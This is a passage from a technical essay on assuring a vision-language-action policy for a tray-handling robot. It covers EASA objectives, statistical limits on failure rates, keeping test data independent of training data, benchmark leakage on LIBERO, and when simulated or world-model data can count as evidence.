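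The Act also requires providers to give companies that build on their models some information about the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected it. Most free and open-source models are exempt from this duty. A company that licenses a closed backbone may therefore receive better documentation, in confidence, than one that downloads an open backbone, and should ask for it before signing a contract.

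### Testing the finished policy

A test on the target robot doesn't depend on knowing what the backbone learned from. Suppose the company fixes the policy and then runs *n* independent trials that follow the mix of ordinary work. If *p̂* is the failure rate it observes, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit on the true rate *p*, with 95% confidence:

*p* ≤ *p̂* + √(ln 20 / 2*n*).

With 18 failures in the company's 228 ordinary trials, *p̂* is 7.9%, the added margin is 8.1 percentage points and the limit is 16%. The formula doesn't use the training data or the size of the network, so it still works where EASA's MLEAP project found limits for deep networks inconclusive. More exact methods give a tighter limit.

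This is a strong argument for treating the policy as a black box, and EASA's short list for off-the-shelf models already relies heavily on tests. But the limit covers only conditions like those in the trials. Test designers who know the workshop will think of low light and heavy trays, but the backbone may have learned associations they would not think of, such as one between a printed word and an object. Searching the training data could reveal some of these. Without access to the data, the company has to rely on testing a wide range of odd objects, labels and wording, and on logging surprises once the robot is in use.

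### Freezing the backbone

The company could also leave the backbone's weights unchanged and train only the parts that produce actions. EASA describes freezing the early layers as the usual practice in transfer learning, and Li and colleagues report that robot developers typically freeze the vision encoder or change it only slightly. However, *OpenVLA* reports getting good performance only by retraining the encoders.

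Freezing the encoder makes evidence about it easier to reuse. If tests show that a frozen encoder distinguishes clear plastic from the shelf behind it, that result holds after every later round of fine-tuning. However, freezing also preserves any faults in the encoder, and it provides no information about the original training data.

Low-rank adaptation, which OpenVLA's developers used to make fine-tuning cheaper, is a compromise. It leaves an original weight matrix *W* intact and learns a small correction:

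*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, and *B* and *A* are thin matrices with an inner dimension of 32, the correction has 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in *W*. The company can archive what it added and remove it to recover the original *W*. But the correction can affect every output of that layer, so its small size doesn't show that the behaviour changes little. EASA's definition of transfer learning covers this case as well, so the longer list of objectives still applies.

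Whichever method it uses, the company should store its own copy of the backbone. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that certifying a system once, before deployment, suits foundation models poorly because they may be updated and their surroundings change. The company can avoid the first problem by downloading the weights, which stay the same until someone replaces them. The problem is much more serious when the model runs on a supplier's servers, because the supplier could change the model without the company noticing.

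EASA sets out which objectives reopen after four kinds of change. Moving the tray robot to another workshop would be a change of installation, which needs new data for the new conditions but no new data requirements. A new on-board computer needs no new data collection, and most of the work is converting and retesting the model. Giving the robot a different job reopens nearly all the objectives, while newer training software reopens the training objectives but not data collection. Replacing the backbone is none of these four changes, and since it can alter every movement, the company should treat the result as a new policy.

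### Limiting what depends on the backbone

EASA has begun to consider large language models. Waller listed them in 2025 among the technologies that need guidance, and EASA put them on the programme of its AI conference in September 2026. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the first chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that the document brings generative language models into scope and cautiously opens the way for off-the-shelf models, subject to "strict criticality limits" and careful performance evaluation. The essay does not specify the criticality levels.

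Issue 02 is clearer, because it rules out level A and B items for now. Robots have no equivalent levels, so the closest restriction is to keep the policy out of safety functions. A laser scanner and conventional software would then stop the arm when a person comes too close, whatever the backbone outputs.

EASA's 2026 paper for civil aviation directors applies similar reasoning to AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it must be qualified if a safety-related activity relies on that output unchecked. By analogy, the tray company needs less evidence about the backbone where separate software can check each movement before the arm makes it.

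Such checks are feasible for speed, reach and distance from people, but much harder for the quality of a grip. If the policy mistakes a clear tray's edge for its reflection and lifts the tray by one corner, every movement can be within limits until the tray falls. The stopping function prevents the arm from striking someone, but it can't keep it from dropping the tray, so the company still needs evidence about how often the policy drops trays.

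## Keeping test data independent of the training data

Only trials can show how often the policy drops a tray, and their results are reliable only if those trials didn't influence the policy. EASA's *Concept Paper* calls for separate data points and "a certain level of statistical independence" between data sets, but doesn't specify the level. An assessor can check four kinds of separation for a policy trained in several rounds.

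| Level | Requirement | How it can fail for the tray robot | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data points | No image or command is in both sets | Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical but count as different | File hashes |
| Episodes | Each recording stays whole, in one set | An operator records the same tray on the same shelf twice in five minutes | Episode identifiers |
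| Sources | The sets share no site, object or operator | The backbone's web data includes a catalogue photograph of the test tray | The company's own records, but not undisclosed data |
| Decisions | No test result influences the design | The company keeps whichever version did best in the test rooms | A log of every test and every change |

Separating individual data points does very little on its own to make the test data independent. Suppose the company held out a random 10% of its 1.2 million images. The chance that both neighbours of a held-out image, a tenth of a second away, were also held out is 1%, so about 99% of the test images would have a near-copy in the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan in which splitting samples from a common source between training and test data was among the most common kinds of leakage. It also cites work on language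 models in which a search for exact copies missed paraphrased test questions. A hash check could similarly miss a converted or augmented copy of a robot episode.

Keeping sources apart is harder, and the company should separate only some of them. The training and test sets should both include the same five tray types, because the robot will handle those in service. The rooms, individual trays and nearby loose objects should differ between the sets, because they will vary in service. Different people should also set out the trays for each set, since an operator who always turns the barcode outwards would do so in both.

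Nobody can fully separate the sources of training and test data when the pretraining data is unknown. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tested 12 VLA models on its benchmark but could not rule out that their pretraining data overlapped with the benchmark's tasks.

### Near-perfect scores on LIBERO

A test can be misleading when only its episodes are separate from the training data, as in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a Franka arm. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations, and developers usually fine-tune a policy on these before testing it on the same tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that the tests keep the instructions, objects, surroundings and success conditions from training, and change only the objects' starting positions, by amounts that are hard to see.

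Zhou and colleagues' benchmark changes more. It alters the objects' appearance, moves them further, rewords the instruction, sets a different task or replaces the surroundings, and it can combine most of these changes. They ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on it, with 50 trials per task. Success rates that had exceeded 90% fell to zero in some conditions, mainly when objects moved or the task changed. In one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two models failed every trial. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for where it usually stood.

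Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven conditions one at a time and built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. These are some of the success rates from their first experiments:

| Policy | Original tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 80.0% |
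| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 78.5% |

Fine-tuning a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations made with the same automated process as the test scenes raised its total score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with the camera moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose. Because one process produced both the training and the test scenes, the result doesn't show how well the policy would cope with other kinds of camera changes.

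Some policies did much better in 2026. *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5. *La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reported up to 88.0% on a corrected version of the benchmark. The released evaluation program had added the settings of each alteration to most instructions, so most tests changed two things at once. Correcting this raised one policy's score from 51.5% to 70.8% and left another's at 86.2%. The improvements are real, but some may come from design choices that happen to suit LIBERO-Plus's scenes, which have been public for a year.

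A high score on LIBERO or LIBERO-Plus is weak evidence that a policy can do more than reuse its demonstrations. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) controlled the simulated arm without training a policy. Their program stored about 137,000 moments from the LIBERO demonstrations. At each step, it found the 13 stored moments most similar to the current one, each from a different demonstration, and combined the actions that had followed them. It succeeded in 91.7% of LIBERO trials and on 82.4% of 420 LIBERO-Plus scenes, where it outperformed seven of the nine VLA policies tested.

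The tray company could try the same thing in a few practice rooms. If looking up its 3,000 demonstrations works nearly as well as the policy, those rooms are too similar to the training rooms to test generalisation well.

### When test results shape the policy

During training, developers save many versions of a policy, called checkpoints. *MemoryVLA* (2025) evaluated its policy on LIBERO every 1,000 steps and reported the best checkpoint's success rate. In *GenPA* (2026), three checkpoints from a single training run scored 97.20%, 97.60% and 98.45%, so picking the highest can raise the reported score by about a percentage point, partly through luck. *GenPA* evaluated its selected checkpoints again with new random seeds, which removes the luck but not any tuning to the tasks themselves. *VLAFlow* (2026) uses the 100,000-step checkpoint for every LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus result instead of choosing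 by score.

Choosing the version with the highest test score tends to overstate how well it performs. If the tray company trained 20 versions that each had a true success rate of 90%, and tested each one in 600 trials, the best would score about 92.3% by chance alone.

If a developer changes the training data in response to a failed test, the test set is no longer fully independent, which is why EASA warns that the developer may then need a new one. Suppose the policy drops clear plastic trays in the dimmest of the six test rooms. The company records 200 more demonstrations with clear trays in dim light, retrains, and finds that the drops stop. The policy may well be better, but the company fixed a weakness it found in those six rooms, and other rooms would have exposed other weaknesses. The second score would probably overstate how well the policy works in a seventh room.

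EASA has the applicant run the same test data again on the version of the model converted for the target computer. This reuse is safe as long as the applicant doesn't keep adjusting the conversion until the score looks right.

### Why a limit from training data is out of reach

Two of EASA's objectives deal with this directly. LM-04 requires the applicant to give a numerical limit on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error rate measured in development and the rate in operation. The applicant must then verify that limit with the test data under LM-14.

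EASA's example of such a limit uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, *d*. This is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can sort into two classes in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the family is. With *n* independent training samples, and a probability δ that the limit fails, the gap is less than

√{[*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)]/*n*}.

Nobody knows *d* for a large VLA policy. A stand-in is 3 × 10⁹, roughly the number of weights in π0.5, and the true value for a deep network is probably higher. Let the tolerated gap be 0.05 and δ also be 0.05. Then ln(1/δ) is about 3, which is negligible beside three billion, and the condition becomes

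*n*/*d* = 400 ln(2*n*/*d*).

The solution is *n*/*d* ≈ 3,550, so *n* is about 10¹³. If each sample were a 40-second demonstration, recording all the samples would take more than 13 million years.

The number is so large because the limit has to hold for every policy that training could have produced, including those that only memorise the training data. EASA acknowledges that for large networks such limits are often too loose unless there is an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests limits based on testing instead, which don't depend on the model's complexity but need a large test set.

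Hoeffding's inequality, which gave an upper limit on the policy's failure rate when its web data was unknown, is one of these. For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, the company needs

*n* ≥ ln 20/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 600 trials.

The saving is possible because the inequality covers only one policy, fixed before the trials. If the company ran the same 600 trials on 20 versions, all fixed in advance, and kept the best, ln 20 would become ln 400 and the margin would grow to 0.07. If it designed each version using the previous version's results, even a margin of 0.07 would be too small.

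Using this limit for LM-04 would leave nothing separate to check for LM-14, because both would use the same trials. The company could instead predict the failure rate using data from its practice rooms, record the prediction, and then test it with the 600 trials.

### Why six rooms count for so little

The figure of 600 assumes independent trials, but the company ran 100 in each of six rooms. Trials in one room share its lighting, floor and shelves, so their results tend to agree. If ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same room and *m* is the number of trials per room, survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

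*n*eff = *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.1, this gives 600/10.9, or about 55. Using 55 instead of 600 in Hoeffding's inequality raises the margin from 0.05 to about 0.17. If the policy failed in 48 of the 600 trials, or 8%, the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 13% to about 25%.

Using *n*eff in Hoeffding's inequality is an approximation, because the inequality requires fully independent observations, whereas *n*eff is a count adjusted for how much correlation increases the uncertainty of an average. A rigorous version would treat each room's failure rate as a single observation. With six rooms drawn at random, the margin would be √(ln 20/12) = 0.50, which is too wide to be useful.

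The correlation is also an assumption. With an average failure rate of 8%, a ρ of 0.1 means that the rates in different rooms have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The company can compare the failure rates in its six rooms to see whether that is plausible, but six rooms are too few to estimate ρ well.

Running more trials in the same six rooms barely helps, because the trials can never count as more than 6/ρ = 60 independent trials. Ten trials in each of 60 rooms would count as about 316 independent trials, with a margin of 0.07.

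The coverage plan reserved 228 of the 600 trials for the ordinary mix of work, and only those estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. Because they are spread evenly over just six rooms, they are equivalent to about 49 independent trials. That gives a margin of error of 0.18, hardly worse than with all 600. Clustering also weakens the claim about dropped trays. With no drops in 228 independent trials, the upper limit on the drop rate was about 1.3%, but if drops were as correlated within rooms as failures are, it would be roughly 6%.

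The company could avoid having to test in several rooms by limiting its claim to one named workshop and running the trials there. Trials on the same day or with the same batch of trays would still be correlated, and the result would not apply if a customer installed the robot somewhere else.

### Independent trials on real robots

Few companies have 60 rooms, but several organisations can share the work. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread its evaluation over seven universities that all had the robot setup used to record the DROID dataset. An evaluator chooses a scene and a task, then runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. Without knowing which policy is which, the evaluator scores each one's progress from 0 to 100, states a preference and explains it.

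The first RoboArena study compared seven policies and included 612 paired comparisons and 4,284 episodes. To check the rankings, the researchers also ran every policy on every task. RoboArena's ranking matched the ranking from these exhaustive tests more closely than a conventional single-site evaluation did. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,883 sessions and 10,783 episodes as of 17 July 2026.

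In RoboArena, evaluators invent the tasks, so developers can't tune a policy to a fixed list. The training and test data come from less separate sources, since many of the policies learned from DROID recordings made with the same arm, gripper and cameras as the tests. RoboArena also published its evaluation data in August 2025 and February 2026, so later policies can train on earlier tests.

The scheme also depends on its volunteers. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams signed up as evaluators but often left assigned comparisons unfinished, and treats this as a brief episode of gaming. The leaderboard now marks policies that have few results. The article favours evaluations run entirely by the organisers, as on NVIDIA's simulated RoboLab benchmark, although these cover fewer policies. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's rankings correlate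 strongly with RoboArena's, but has paused submissions while it revises the process.

RoboArena could help the tray company choose a policy to buy. It couldn't supply a failure rate for the safety case, because it ranks policies against each other on tasks that don't represent the company's work. The company can still copy RoboArena's best features, which are operators who don't know which policy they are testing, many test sites, and test scenes that the developers don't choose.

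### Building, sealing and retiring a test set

A physical test set consists of rooms, objects, a list of layouts and rules for running the trials. The company could manage one as follows:

1. Write down the claim before choosing anything. Include the places it covers, what counts as a failure, the number of trials, the pass mark and the rule for stopping.
2. Appoint a keeper who has no part in training the policy, preferably from another organisation.
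3. Have the keeper draw rooms at random from a list of places where the robot might work, and collect loose objects from those places. Set some rooms aside for the next test set.
4. Compare the rooms, objects and operators with the training records, and search the demonstrations for images that closely match the test rooms. Ask the policy's developer to search the pooled data too.
5. Seal the set. The keeper locks up the objects, encrypts the layout list and gives the assessor its hash. Nobody puts photographs online or into a web service that might train on them. The developers get separate practice rooms.
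6. Freeze the policy and its settings file, and record their hashes. People who recorded no demonstrations then run each trial once, in random order. They repeat a trial only for faults named in advance, such as a power cut, and report every attempt.
7. Tell the developers only whether the policy passed. Send the details to the safety assessment, and log who sees them.
8. Retire the set when anyone uses its details to change the policy, when images of it become public, or when it no longer resembles the places where the robot works. It can then serve as practice data.

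The developers may be unable to keep to the seventh step after a serious failure. If the arm traps someone's hand during a trial, they must find out how and fix it, even though they can't then use that test set for another test, so the company needs to keep some rooms in reserve. Holding rooms back widens the margin. If the company reserves three of the six rooms, the other three provide 300 trials, which count as about 28 independent trials and give a margin of 0.23.

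Keeping test data secret is also hard when a company wants to share recordings, for example so that suppliers can compare policies on them. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) proposes adding faint patterns to the recorded images. These patterns spoil the images for training but barely affect a finished policy's predictions. A small policy trained on demonstrations protected this way succeeded in at most 7% of trials, compared with 74% to 85% after training on clean ones. The method doesn't stop a supplier from tuning a policy to its test scores, so the company would still need sealed trials.

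### What sealed trials can prove when the pretraining data is unknown

Hoeffding's inequality holds for a measured failure rate whatever data the policy learned from, provided that the company fixes the policy first and then draws the trials at random from the work that the claim covers. Overlap between the test data and the web data used to train the backbone therefore matters less for a failure rate than an assessor might think. If catalogue photographs helped the policy recognise a tray in the trials, they will also help it recognise the same type of tray in service.

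The estimate is too optimistic if the test objects are more common in the backbone's training data than the objects in service are. For instance, the keeper might scatter drinks cans and coffee mugs around the trays, all common in web images, while the real racks hold machined brackets that rarely appear in the training data. Collecting the loose objects from real workplaces avoids most of this problem.

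The trials can't prove that the policy handles objects it has never seen, because nobody can show that an ordinary object was missing from the web data. A company that needs such evidence has to make something new for the test. *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge robot videos, generated all its own clips and kept them unpublished before testing, so no model could have seen them. The paper acknowledges that the scenes and instructions came from public data sets and might still look familiar.

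The tray company could mould a few trays in a shape that no supplier sells and keep them sealed until the trials. If the policy failed more often with these than with the ordinary trays, the cause could be that the shape was unfamiliar or that it was harder to handle. If the policy did equally well, the company would have direct evidence that it can handle a tray it was not trained on, at least in that shape.

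## Using simulated and generated data as evidence

Sixty test rooms cost far more than computer time, so the tray company may want to simulate some of its evidence. How accurate the simulation must be depends on what the company uses it for:

- **Filling gaps in training data.** The company could add simulated recordings of clear plastic trays in dim light. Real trials of the finished policy would then show whether they helped, so the company needs little separate proof that the simulator is accurate.
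- **Testing rare or dangerous cases.** In a simulator, a person can reach under a heavy tray without risk. If the arm does something unsafe, the company can repeat the scene with a real robot and a dummy hand. If the arm behaves well, the company has to show that the simulator would have revealed a problem.
- **Replacing real test data.** Any error in the simulator goes straight into the reported failure rate, and no later trial corrects it. This use needs the strongest proof.

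EASA allows synthetic data to fill gaps, but it prefers real recordings for test data, complemented by synthetic ones. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which are networks that reproduce a slower or larger calculation. Their test data may come entirely from a high-fidelity model. This can work for a network like the one in the MLEAP project that reproduced ACAS Xu's lookup tables, because the tables contain the right answer for each of their entries. The exception doesn't help with the tray robot, because the right answer there is what happens to a real tray. Under objective LM-03, the applicant must also document the credit it seeks from the training environment and qualify that environment accordingly.

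*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lets developers add simulated data where the real system doesn't exist yet, or where collecting real data would be too dangerous or expensive. Developers must record the simulator's configuration so that others can repeat the data collection and validate the simulator. They must also identify the gaps between the simulation and the real world and demonstrate that these don't materially affect safety. If they test the complete system in simulation, they need sufficient confidence that the simulator represents the actual operating environment. The guidance warns that some physical properties, such as friction that changes with wear, are very difficult to simulate and need tests with real hardware. Worn gripper pads could plausibly cause a robot to drop a tray, so a simulator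 may be least reliable for the failures on which the company most needs evidence.

### How developers make the data

A physics simulator stores the shape, mass and friction of each object, calculates the forces many times a second and draws what the cameras would see. The company can vary the lighting, tray weight and camera offset at random between runs, which roboticists call domain randomisation. Each recording has exact values for all ten ODD parameters. But if the engineers enter only the friction of a clean rim, none of the recordings will represent an oily rim, however much the lighting varies.

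Engineers can make the simulated workshop look like the real one by photographing the room from many angles and using software to reconstruct its surfaces. Photographs don't show how much a tray weighs or how far its rim bends, so engineers have to measure those properties separately. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Out and Getting Back*, simulated a robot that sorts objects from a moving conveyor belt. They calibrated the simulated cameras, used measured masses and fitted the simulated controllers to recordings of how the real arm responded.

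The simulator also needs examples of the task. A person can steer the simulated arm a few dozen times, and a program called MimicGen can multiply the results. It cuts each demonstration into segments, each tied to one object, then moves the object and shifts the gripper's path to match. If *O* and *O*′ are matrices for the object's old and new position and orientation, and *G* is the same for the gripper, the new gripper pose is

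*G*′ = *O*′*O*⁻¹*G*,

which keeps the gripper in the same place relative to the object. The program joins the shifted segments, runs them in the simulator and keeps the successful attempts.

In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a simulated kitchen collection with 3,000 demonstrations per task, all derived from 50 human performances. An assessor should treat these as 50 sources and check that every copy of a performance is in the same data set. Liu and colleagues kept a simulated episode if the robot picked up the object and placed it in the right bin. A similar success filter for trays could accept an episode in which the tray scraped an upright before reaching its shelf, so the company would also have to apply the motion limits in DQR-5.

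A world model learns from recorded video to predict what the cameras will see next, so it doesn't need a hand-built scene. Some video models generate a whole episode from an image and an instruction. Others take the robot's commands as input, so a policy can interact with the generated video. The policy outputs a movement, the model generates the resulting images, and the policy responds to them. Users don't have to enter the friction of a rim, but they also can't look up the friction implied by the model's predictions.

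### Estimating the actions in generated video

A video generated from an instruction shows the robot moving but contains no commands, so imitation learning can't use it until they are added. According to *GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA trained its policy for humanoid robots partly on generated video. It tuned video models on 3,000 real robot recordings, generated about 827 hours of video and labelled it with two kinds of estimated action in place of the missing commands.

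One kind comes from an inverse dynamics model, a network that learns from real recordings with known commands to estimate the command that took the robot from one frame to a later one. The other kind is a latent action. One network compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and a second network rebuilds the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. If the rebuilt frame is accurate, the code must describe what changed. Because this method needs no recorded commands, it also works on ordinary video. NVIDIA's *R²D²* describes a version trained on more than 181,000 unlabelled internet videos.

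Both kinds of label can be wrong in ways that are hard to see:

- A gripper squeezing a rim with 10 N can look the same as one squeezing with 30 N, so the estimated command may be too weak to hold a heavy tray.
- If the video shows a tray passing through a shelf upright, the inverse dynamics model still produces a command. A policy that learns this command could push a real tray into a real upright.
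- A latent action may describe a passing colleague or a shaking camera instead of the arm's movement.
- Small errors add up. If each estimated movement is 1 mm too long in the same direction, the gripper is 5 cm out of place after 50 steps.

The company could hide the commands in some of its own recordings, estimate them from the images and measure the error. This would test the labelling but not the generated video, which may show events that can't happen. Replaying a sample of the estimated commands on the real arm, with nobody nearby, would test both.

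### What simulated training data has achieved

Developers often train on both real and simulated recordings, which they call co-training. The sampling weight α is the share of training examples drawn from simulation. Maddukuri and colleagues tried co-training with a robot arm and a humanoid, using 20 to 50 real demonstrations for each of six tasks. The simulated scenes for these tasks only loosely resembled the real ones. The first row below also includes simulated data from unrelated tasks.

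| Real-robot test | Real data only | Real and simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Average over six tasks | 45.3% | 83.2% |
| Unfamiliar objects, arm | 33% | 50% |
| Unfamiliar objects, humanoid | 10% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar positions, arm | 11% | 28% |
| Unfamiliar positions, humanoid | 43% | 100% |

"Unfamiliar" here means absent from the real demonstrations. The simulated data varied both objects and positions, so the last four rows show that it can fill known gaps, which is the use EASA allows when data is incomplete.

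Success rates depended heavily on α and the simulated camera's position. In one task with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the humanoid succeeded 95% of the time when α was 99%, but as little as 60% of the time at higher values. Leaving the simulated camera in its default position lowered success from 95% to 70% on that task, and from 67% to 56% on one of the arm's tasks. An assessor therefore needs the value of α and the simulator's camera settings along with the files.

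Besides matching the cameras, *OpenViTac* (2026) aligned coordinate frames, units, gripper conventions and control frequency before mixing its data. Mismatches in these four are also common sources of faults in pooled recordings from real robots.

NVIDIA has used simulation on a much larger scale. Its *Building a Synthetic Motion Generation Pipeline for Humanoid Robot Learning* reports that it generated 780,000 simulated demonstrations in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human recording. Adding them to the real data improved GR00T N1's performance by 40%. For the next version, GR00T N1.5, developers used generated video. NVIDIA's *Enhance Robot Learning with Synthetic Trajectory Data Generated by World Foundation Models* reports that development took 36 hours, compared with nearly three months for collecting the data by hand.

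Liu and colleagues found in October 2026 that simulated data can also help pretrained policies. On the sorting task, adding about 1,500 simulated episodes to 100 real demonstrations raised the success of a policy trained from scratch from 52% to 86% over 50 real trials. With the same mixture, a pretrained policy reached 90%, at least as high as it did after fine-tuning on 1,000 real demonstrations. Carefully calibrating the simulator added 18 percentage points on average, and making the simulated movements resemble human ones added 10. Many of the confidence intervals overlap, so those two figures are less certain than the overall gain.

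Adding real data to simulated training data does not always improve a policy. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations completed one task in 11 of 20 trials, and a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone did better. *SimVLA* (2026) reports that a mobile robot trained without real-world data worked in unfamiliar real environments.

These are good reasons for the tray company to try simulated training data, although it may gain less because it already has 3,000 real demonstrations. However, the policy could pick up movements that no operator would make. In one of Liu and colleagues' trials, the robot approached an object as a human would, missed it, then accelerated backwards along the belt to catch it, a movement typical of the simulated data. This worked in the trial, but a similar sudden movement near a person could be dangerous,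 so the limits in DQR-5 matter here too. The company should also spread the simulated demonstrations over all conditions, so that the policy doesn't learn to slow down for simulated-looking images instead of for people.

### Whether simulators rank policies correctly

Using a simulator for testing is more demanding, because the simulated result becomes the evidence. SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes from 2024, established a common way to check such results. Policies trained only on real recordings ran in a tuned simulator that recreated the starting conditions of real trials, and their simulated success rates correlated strongly with their real ones.

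They also introduced a measure called mean maximum rank violation. Let *R*ᵢ be the real success rate of policy *i*, and let *V*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 if it doesn't. For *n* policies, the measure is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|*V*ᵢⱼ.

If two policies succeed 90% and 60% of the time in the real world and the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, the result is 0.30. If the real rates are 90% and 89%, the same ranking error gives only 0.01.

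In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this measure to Veo, a video model they had tuned on robot recordings. They compared Veo's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on a two-armed robot. Veo ranked the policies accurately across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, but its predicted success rates were too low.

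The researchers also edited images to add unfamiliar objects, distractors and backgrounds, then built the same scenes in the real world. For the best policy, Veo's ranking of these changes by difficulty had a rank violation of 0.06. The correlation with real success rates was 0.86, but this is weak evidence because the test covered so few kinds of change.

World models can also produce estimates that are too high. *WorldGym* (2025) added random noise to a policy's actions, and its world model greatly overestimated how often the noisy versions succeeded, though it still ranked them correctly. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pre-VLA* that poor actions can lead a world model to show distorted physics or false successes. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, because the model is least reliable when the policy behaves badly. The company also can't apply a standard correction,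 because one model's estimates were too low and another's were too high.

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared seven world models in more than 324,000 generated trials and found that the best evaluators were not simply those with the most photorealistic frames. The number of sampling steps can matter too. A video model typically refines each image over several of these steps, and engineers can use fewer to save time. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models ranked two policies, Octo and OpenVLA, in the reverse of their real order when they used only two steps.

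To validate a simulator, the company also has to run the same policy in the simulator and on the real robot. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) matched 906 episodes on a real robot and its digital twin, but the real robot ran a policy trained only on real data, while the twin ran a separate policy trained only in simulation. Any difference in the results could therefore come from the policies or from the simulator.

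The company could also train the policy on a little simulated data so that its simulated score better reflects its real performance. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) cites two projects that did this. However, the simulator then supplies both training and test data, so the policy may do well in simulated tests partly because it was trained on the same artificial images. The company would therefore have to repeat the comparison with real trials after the extra training.

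### Looking for dangerous behaviour

A simulator can reveal dangerous behaviour even if its failure rates are inaccurate. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes that contained hazards and let a policy act in them. The simulated robot made contact with a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still in the way. The researchers recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved unsafely in the same ways.

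The tray company could generate scenes in which a hand reaches into the rack as the gripper closes, then repeat the worst ones with a foam hand. Each confirmed case would be solid evidence of a hazard, even if the simulator is inaccurate on average. But confirming the cases Veo found doesn't show how many it missed, so a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that there is no hazard.

Two of Veo's limits are particularly important for this robot. The generated episodes lasted eight seconds, but moving a tray takes about 40. Veo also simulated contact with small objects unreliably, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Veo would need to simulate contact accurately to show a tray slipping because the gripper holds too little of its rim.

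### Validating the simulator on paired trials

The company should validate its simulator before using it to support a claim:

1. State the credit sought. For example, the simulated failure rate will be within 5 percentage points of the real one at every level of every ODD parameter.
2. Freeze the simulator and record every setting, including the number of sampling steps in a world model.
3. Run real trials, then run the same policy in the simulator from the same starting conditions. Use some of these pairs to tune the simulator, and keep pairs from other rooms for the final check.
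4. Include some weak policies, in case the simulator turns bad movements into successes.
5. Compare the results separately for each parameter level and type of failure. A simulator could get the total right by predicting too many collisions and too few drops.
6. Give credit only for the levels that pass, then run the simulated tests for the claim. Repeat the check after changing the policy, the simulator or the ODD.

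The check can be expensive. Suppose the simulated and real outcomes differ in 10% of pairs, with errors equally common in both directions. To measure the difference in failure rates to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the company needs

1.96² × 0.1/0.05² ≈ 154 pairs

at each level. One trial covers one level of all ten parameters, so a balanced plan needs 5 × 154 = 770 real trials, more than the 600 in the company's whole test. Trials that share a room would push the number higher. Even then, a simulator that passes for heavy trays and for dim light could still be wrong when the two occur together.

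Replacing real trials therefore saves little unless the company can reuse the simulator for many later versions of the policy with smaller repeat checks. A simulator used only to decide where to look for failures needs far fewer pairs.

### When the ranking is right and the failure rate is wrong

Suppose the company runs four versions of its policy 200 times each on the real robot, then repeats every trial in its simulator.

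| Version | Simulated failures | Real failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (2%) | 16 (8%) |
| B | 8 (4%) | 26 (13%) |
| C | 14 (7%) | 36 (18%) |
| D | 24 (12%) | 60 (30%) |

The simulator ranks all four correctly, so the rank violation is zero, and the correlation between the two sets of rates is 0.998. Neither measure shows that the simulator misses three-quarters of version A's failures. Rank violation uses only the order of the simulated rates, and correlation doesn't change if all the simulated rates are doubled or raised by 10 points. Engineers who examine version A's 16 real failures find that 11 were heavy trays slipping out of the gripper, but the rims in the simulator never slip.

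The company then runs version A another 10,000 times in the simulator and counts 200 failures. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 3.2% on the simulated failure rate, well below the 8% measured on the real robot. The extra runs estimate the failure rate in the simulator more precisely, but they can't correct for the missing slips.

Some claims survive this discovery:

- "Version A fails less often than version D" survives. The real difference is 22 percentage points, with an uncertainty of about 7 either way.
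- "Version A fails less often than version B" is not yet established. The simulator agrees with the real ranking, but the real difference is only 5 points, with an uncertainty of about 6.
- "Version A can hit the upright when the camera is 5 mm out of position" survives if the simulator revealed the problem and the real robot repeated it.
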